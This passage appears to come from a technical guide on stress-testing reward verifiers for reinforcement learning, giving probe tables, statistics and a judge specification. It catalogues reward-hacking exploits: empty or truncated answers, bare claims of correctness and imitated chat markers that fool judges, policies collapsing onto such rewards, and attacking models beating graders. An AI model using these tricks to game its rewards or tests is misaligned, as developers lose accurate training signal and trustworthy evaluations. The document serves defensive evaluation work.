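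Even a careful audit can miss faults, so developers should keep using the suite during training and add each new exploit to it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run whose developers audited the environments beforehand but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One open coding environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the version history.

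### State the property and collect trusted labels

The first step is to write down what the reward should measure, precisely enough to settle borderline answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested the Math-Verify library on 100 generated answers, and the library accepted ten of the 60 that the paper labelled wrong. All ten contained the right value somewhere in the text but did not mark it as the final answer. The false positive rate is 17% if the task requires a marked final answer, but zero if it doesn't, since those ten answers are then arguably correct. For a mathematics judge, the written definition should also specify how much rounding to allow, whether the reasoning counts, and whether a response that gives two answers can be right.

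The labels have to come from a source more reliable than the verifier. Huang and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4o's labels and people's varied by dataset, from a kappa of 0.96 on one mathematics dataset to 0.91 on general science, so developers should check a sample of the labels from each dataset they use.

Successful attacks need checking too, because an attacker sometimes solves the task. When Rajan withheld the reference patch from the attacking model, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference fix. Running the code is a better check than asking a model. In the same audit, a language model judged whether new tests blocked known bad patches, and 30 of the 61 positive verdicts that execution could settle were wrong. Gupta and Joshi relied on verdicts of this kind when they reported repairing 9 out of 11 coding tasks. Only eight of those tasks had an exploit, and execution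 confirmed a repair for two.

The suite's own software can also fail. One of Rajan's scripts applied whichever parts of a patch fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway, so it tested a different patch from the one it reported. A suite for testing a judge has a similar problem if it counts unreadable verdicts as rejections, because a judge that never finishes a verdict will then look perfectly robust. The suite should stop the test on errors like these or count them separately.

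### Write probes by mechanism

The 13 patterns in the suite by Huang and colleagues are a good starting point. For each problem, the suite picks one wording of each pattern at random, so each wording of a six-wording pattern is tested on only about 78 of the 471 problems. It is safer to test every wording on every problem and report the worst wording's result alongside the mean.

A longer list of strings adds little if the verifier wrongly accepts them all for the same reason, so the table groups probes by the likely reason for each error.

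| Likely reason | Probe | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| The judge solves the question itself | Empty response, colon, opener | Qwen2.5-72B |
| The judge completes unfinished work | A real solution cut off before its answer | General-Verifier |
| The judge believes a claim in the response | A bare assertion of correctness | Qwen2.5-32B |
| The judge takes the response for part of its template | Imitated headings or chat markers | Omni-Judge |
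| The extractor picks the wrong part | Right value in passing, wrong final answer | Checkers that take the first number |
| The tolerance is too wide | Answers wrong by one, at several magnitudes | A cascade of mathematics checks |
| The scoring rule rewards form | Padded, split or merged steps | Several process reward models |

Li and colleagues sorted their Omni-Judge strings into nine mechanism classes, which are easy to apply. Two language models that saw only the class names and one-line definitions sorted the strings almost exactly as the handwritten rules had (kappa of at least 0.93). But the classes describe what a string looks like, so two strings in the same class may work for different reasons. The classes also leave out the empty response, so a suite has to add it.

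For process reward models, Tiwari and colleagues built PRM-BiasBench by having GPT-4o edit existing solutions in eight ways. GPT-4o then checked that each harmless edit kept the same operations, results and conclusion, and that each harmful edit contained the intended error. Finally, people reviewed every original-edited pair whose score had changed by more than 0.5, and the researchers excluded pairs with unclear or faulty edits.

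The second stage can miss faulty edits. If GPT-4o inserts a harmless assumption and its own check doesn't catch this, a sound PRM will not change the score, so nobody reviews the pair and the result counts as a PRM failure. Reviewers should instead check a random sample of every kind of edit without seeing the scores. One of the paper's own examples contains an algebra error, going from 8x/4 = 12/4 to x = 3 when x is 1.5. The edit only makes the wording longer, so the pair is still a fair test of whether wording matters, but the solution is wrong both before and after.

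Developers can generate many more probes automatically by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* alters answers to simple tasks, runs a lenient and a strict verifier on each one, and records both verdicts. Developers then inspect the answers that only the lenient verifier accepts. The strict verifier can also be wrong, so this comparison misses any error that both verifiers make.

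### Add correct answers in odd formats

A verifier that rejects everything would pass every test so far. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a standard validator for structured data accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. The paper therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs a verifier can parse, alongside the false positive rate.

The same paper found that a stricter mathematics checker avoided Math-Verify's ten false positives, while coverage fell from 90% to 76%. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers in the set, although the paper presents the result as a trade-off. Measuring how often the stricter checker rejects correct answers would take more unusual correct answers.

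Huang and colleagues collected correct answers that a rule-based checker had failed to match to the reference. For example, one response gives 45° where the reference is π/4, and another writes out n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference is the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. Automatic rewrites that cannot change the meaning, like those Xin used, supply many more. The set should include hard questions, because a verifier can reject many more correct answers to these than to easy ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without references, that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest.

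Rerunning stored correct solutions can miss faults that a repair introduces into a grader. Zeng and colleagues describe a patched grader that passed all 11 stored solutions to a task but failed a new one, because the patch had stopped a necessary file from reaching the grader. They found the fault only because a fresh agent solved the task again.

### What a count of acceptances means

Suppose ten strings each fool a judge on 10% of questions, independently of one another. The chance that at least one works on a given question is

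1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

A suite should report both the single-string rate and this combined rate, with the number of strings behind the second.

If a judge accepts none of 300 independent probes, its true acceptance rate could still be about 1%, since a judge with that rate has roughly a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of accepting none. The probes can also miss a rare kind of question on which the judge always fails. If that kind makes up 0.2% of the training data, 300 random questions have a 55% chance of including no example of it.

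Several answers to the same question also provide less evidence than as many answers to different questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors across eight answers to one question. By the formula used for correlated judges, those eight answers count as about 1.7 independent ones. Eight answers to each of 100 questions therefore count as about 170 instead of 800, and zero acceptances would be consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to 1.8% instead of 0.4%.

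The longer the run, the lower the acceptance rate needs to be. In a run of 8,000 answers, a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% appears about eight times. If the judge accepts it 10% of the time, the policy will receive about one reward for it, before training has made it more common. The expected number of rewards is N × p × e, where N is the number of answers, p the probability of the behaviour and e its acceptance rate. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per step, or 3.7 million in 450 steps. At that size, even a behaviour with a probability of 0.01% and an acceptance rate of 1% would be rewarded three or four times.

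### Check rankings when the reward is a score

Acceptance rates do not apply directly to verifiers that give graded scores, so Arunkumar and colleagues devised an audit for these that needs no policy. They took 60 access-control decisions and generated explanations of known quality for each, ranging from faithful to padded, partial and irrelevant. The audit measures selection error, which is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. It also measures the signed gap, which is the verifier's average score minus the true average.

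The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. The error was 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier, which ignores surplus reasons, and 0.048 or less for the verifiers with coarse categories. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the selection error between correct and wrong answers is (1 − J)/2, where J = TPR − FPR, so the selection error adds no information beyond the TPR and FPR.

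The audit gave the researchers' language-model judge a selection error of only 0.090 and a slightly negative signed gap, correctly predicting that the judge would do little harm. The researchers had expected hacking because the judge scored the policy's explanations well above their true quality at the start of training, but the policy ended level with those trained on exact rewards.

The size of the damage is harder to predict. For verifiers that score too high, their first set of runs fitted

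damage ≈ 1.81 × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u the share of updates in which rewards differed within a group. One sufficiency run had such differences in 82 of 150 updates, so the formula gives a loss of about 0.21 in true reward, close to the observed 0.20. However, the researchers fitted the formula after those runs, and the same verifier did less than half as much damage on other software.

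### Search, train, repair and search again

The next step is to search for attacks on the verifier being tested, since strings found on other models may not expose its faults. The search should include at least one attacker that receives only scores, as a policy does. It should also be repeated, because one search is rarely enough. In three identical runs, Rajan's stronger attacker found exploits on 28, 29 and 28 of 49 tasks, and the three runs together covered 35 different tasks.

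A short closed-loop test then shows whether a policy finds an exploit on its own. The minimum length for this test is hard to determine. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, policies began hacking the fine-tuned verifier at about step 450 on one mathematics dataset, step 400 on another and step 200 on science questions. Each run used 32 GPUs for about three days. Li and colleagues saw policies collapse in runs of only 8,000 answers, fewer than in a single step of the larger runs. Their policy was small and made 500 updates at a high learning rate, so it could change quickly on little data.

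A red-teaming test that uses little compute needs a positive control. Developers can run the same policy with the same settings against a verifier with a planted fault, such as accepting any answer that contains a phrase the policy already uses fairly often. If the policy doesn't exploit that fault, its failure to exploit the real verifier is little evidence that the real verifier is robust.

Before repairing anything, developers should set aside whole families of attack, with every probe for a given mechanism in the same family. Holding out a few strings mostly tests whether the verifier has memorised the others. Li and colleagues held out strings that came from other model families. This is stricter, but not as strict as holding out a whole mechanism, because the same mechanism can appear in both sets. Once developers use a held-out attack family to guide a repair, they need a new one.

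Each repair should be followed by another search for attacks. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, with access to the grader's code, succeeded in 96.1% of attacks before the first round of repair, 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. More than half of the drop came in the first two rounds, but the rate was still falling at the end.

Repairing a verifier one change at a time shows which repairs matter. A deliberately faulty mathematics checker in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer lowered this to 23%, adding a check for contradictory answers had no further effect, and reading numbers more strictly lowered it to zero.

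### Do suites predict training?

The table compares static and closed-loop results for eight verifiers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B from the off-the-shelf model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Verifier | Static result | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Bad: accepted 18.8% of misleading answers | Hacked from about step 450 |
| Qwen3-30B | Bad: at least one unfamiliar string passed on 98.3% of questions | Collapse in 8 of 20 runs |
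| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Bad: accepted 12.3% of misleading answers | No hacking in one run |
| Omni-Judge | Bad: at least one discovered string passed on 99.4% of MATH questions | No collapse |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | Good: gradient attack failed to raise its scores | Reward of 1.0, accuracy of 0% |
| General-Verifier | Good: strings found on other judges passed on at most 3.8% of questions | Collapse in 5 of 5 runs |
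| xVerify-3B | Good: accepted 0.4% of misleading answers | Stayed within 0.004 of the oracle in one run |
| Retrained Qwen3-30B | Good: at least one unfamiliar string passed on 0.4% of questions | No collapse in 20 runs |

Static and closed-loop results agree for four verifiers and disagree for the other four. We can't estimate the general accuracy of static tests from this sample, because eight verifiers are too few and the tests differ from one verifier to the next.

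Two verifiers did badly in static tests but were not hacked, for different reasons. Omni-Judge is mainly vulnerable to imitated chat markers, which the small policy never learned to write. A suite can check for this in advance by sampling the starting policy and counting how often it writes anything like each probe. The single clean run with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B may have been luck, so this verifier needs testing with more seeds before it can be considered safe.

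In the two opposite cases, the suite lacked a simple probe. The policy trained against the Qwen PRM wrote only an opening sentence. Submitting that sentence alone would have exposed the fault immediately, but neither the gradient attack nor any of the eight edits in PRM-BiasBench removes the solution. General-Verifier approved unfinished solutions, and the strings found on other judges did not test for this. Cutting off the policy's own solutions at several points, including before the first word, would have tested for both faults with very little effort.

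In the channel Huang and colleagues used, General-Verifier shows the opposite mismatch, with a worse static result but a better policy. A static result therefore predicts training outcomes only for the channel where developers obtained it.

A verifier that fails a static test is worth repairing even if the first policy doesn't exploit the fault, because a later one might. Passing is weak evidence of robustness if the suite has no incomplete answers.

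### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol so that readers can compare results across studies. The table summarises it.

| Theme | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, extraction settings, coverage and output limit, with the final evaluation's grader listed separately |
| Verifier error | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training; random or systematic structure; adversarial probes; invalid responses |
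| Training | Oracle reward beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; variation between seeds; success in one attempt and in several |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; runs with random and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | Accuracy of the rewards as well as of the generated labels |
| Data and release | Checked reference answers; training examples filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code |

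Reporting both checkpoints is important because the best one alone can hide a later collapse. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the hacked policy at its best checkpoint was slightly ahead of the policy trained with rules alone, but the run later collapsed. Reporting only that checkpoint would have made the run look like a small success.

The protocol includes adversarial probes but doesn't require reports to state the attacker's access or search budget. Reports should state both, and name the attack families that the developers held out.

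### A specification for one mathematics judge

Suppose a developer plans to train a policy on competition problems, using a language-model judge that is given the reference and outputs YES or NO. The developer sorts the problems into three bands by the starting policy's success rate, which is 2% in the hardest band. The pass marks are illustrative and would change with that rate.

| Part | Specification |
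|---|---|
| Property | The response gives one final answer, equal in value to the reference; reasoning does not count |
| Channel | Fixed model version, template, output limit and parser; unreadable verdicts counted separately |
| Questions | 900 from the training data, 300 in each band |
| Wrong answers | 40 fixed strings covering every reason in the table of probes that applies to a judge, each alone on all 900 questions; real solutions cut off at three points; near misses |
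| Appended attacks | The ten strongest strings, added to real wrong solutions and compared with the same solutions unchanged |
| Correct answers | 900 real solutions that people have checked, and 900 equivalent rewrites |
| Search | One search among likely strings and one using scores only, each repeated three times with a stated budget |
| Held-out families | Template imitations and claims of correctness, unused until the final test |
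| Closed-loop test | Ten seeds with the real judge and three with a planted fault; exact matching plus human reading as the oracle |
| Pass marks | At most one acceptance per 300 for each string in each band; at least 95% of correct answers accepted in each band; no hacking with the real judge; hacking in all three control runs |

The limit of one acceptance in 300 comes from the condition e > m. In the hardest band, a string that replaces the answer earns more than an honest attempt if the judge accepts it more than 2% of the time. One acceptance in 300 puts the true rate below about 1.6% at 95% confidence, while two would allow a rate of 2.1%, which is over the threshold. A string with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass this test less than 2% of the time. The easier bands could tolerate higher rates in theory, but a habit the policy learns on one question can spread to others, so the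 same limit applies to all three bands.

Any exploit that the verifier accepts raises reward on questions the starting policy never solves, so the developer can leave those questions out of training at first. This sacrifices little training signal, because the policy would learn nothing from them even with a sound verifier. Appending a string also raises reward if it works at any rate above zero, so the developer should repair the verifier if a string gets even a few more real wrong solutions accepted.

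Even if none of ten runs collapses, the true collapse rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The developer should therefore keep recording the oracle reward in the main run and read a sample of highly rewarded answers at every checkpoint, starting with the shortest and the most repetitive.
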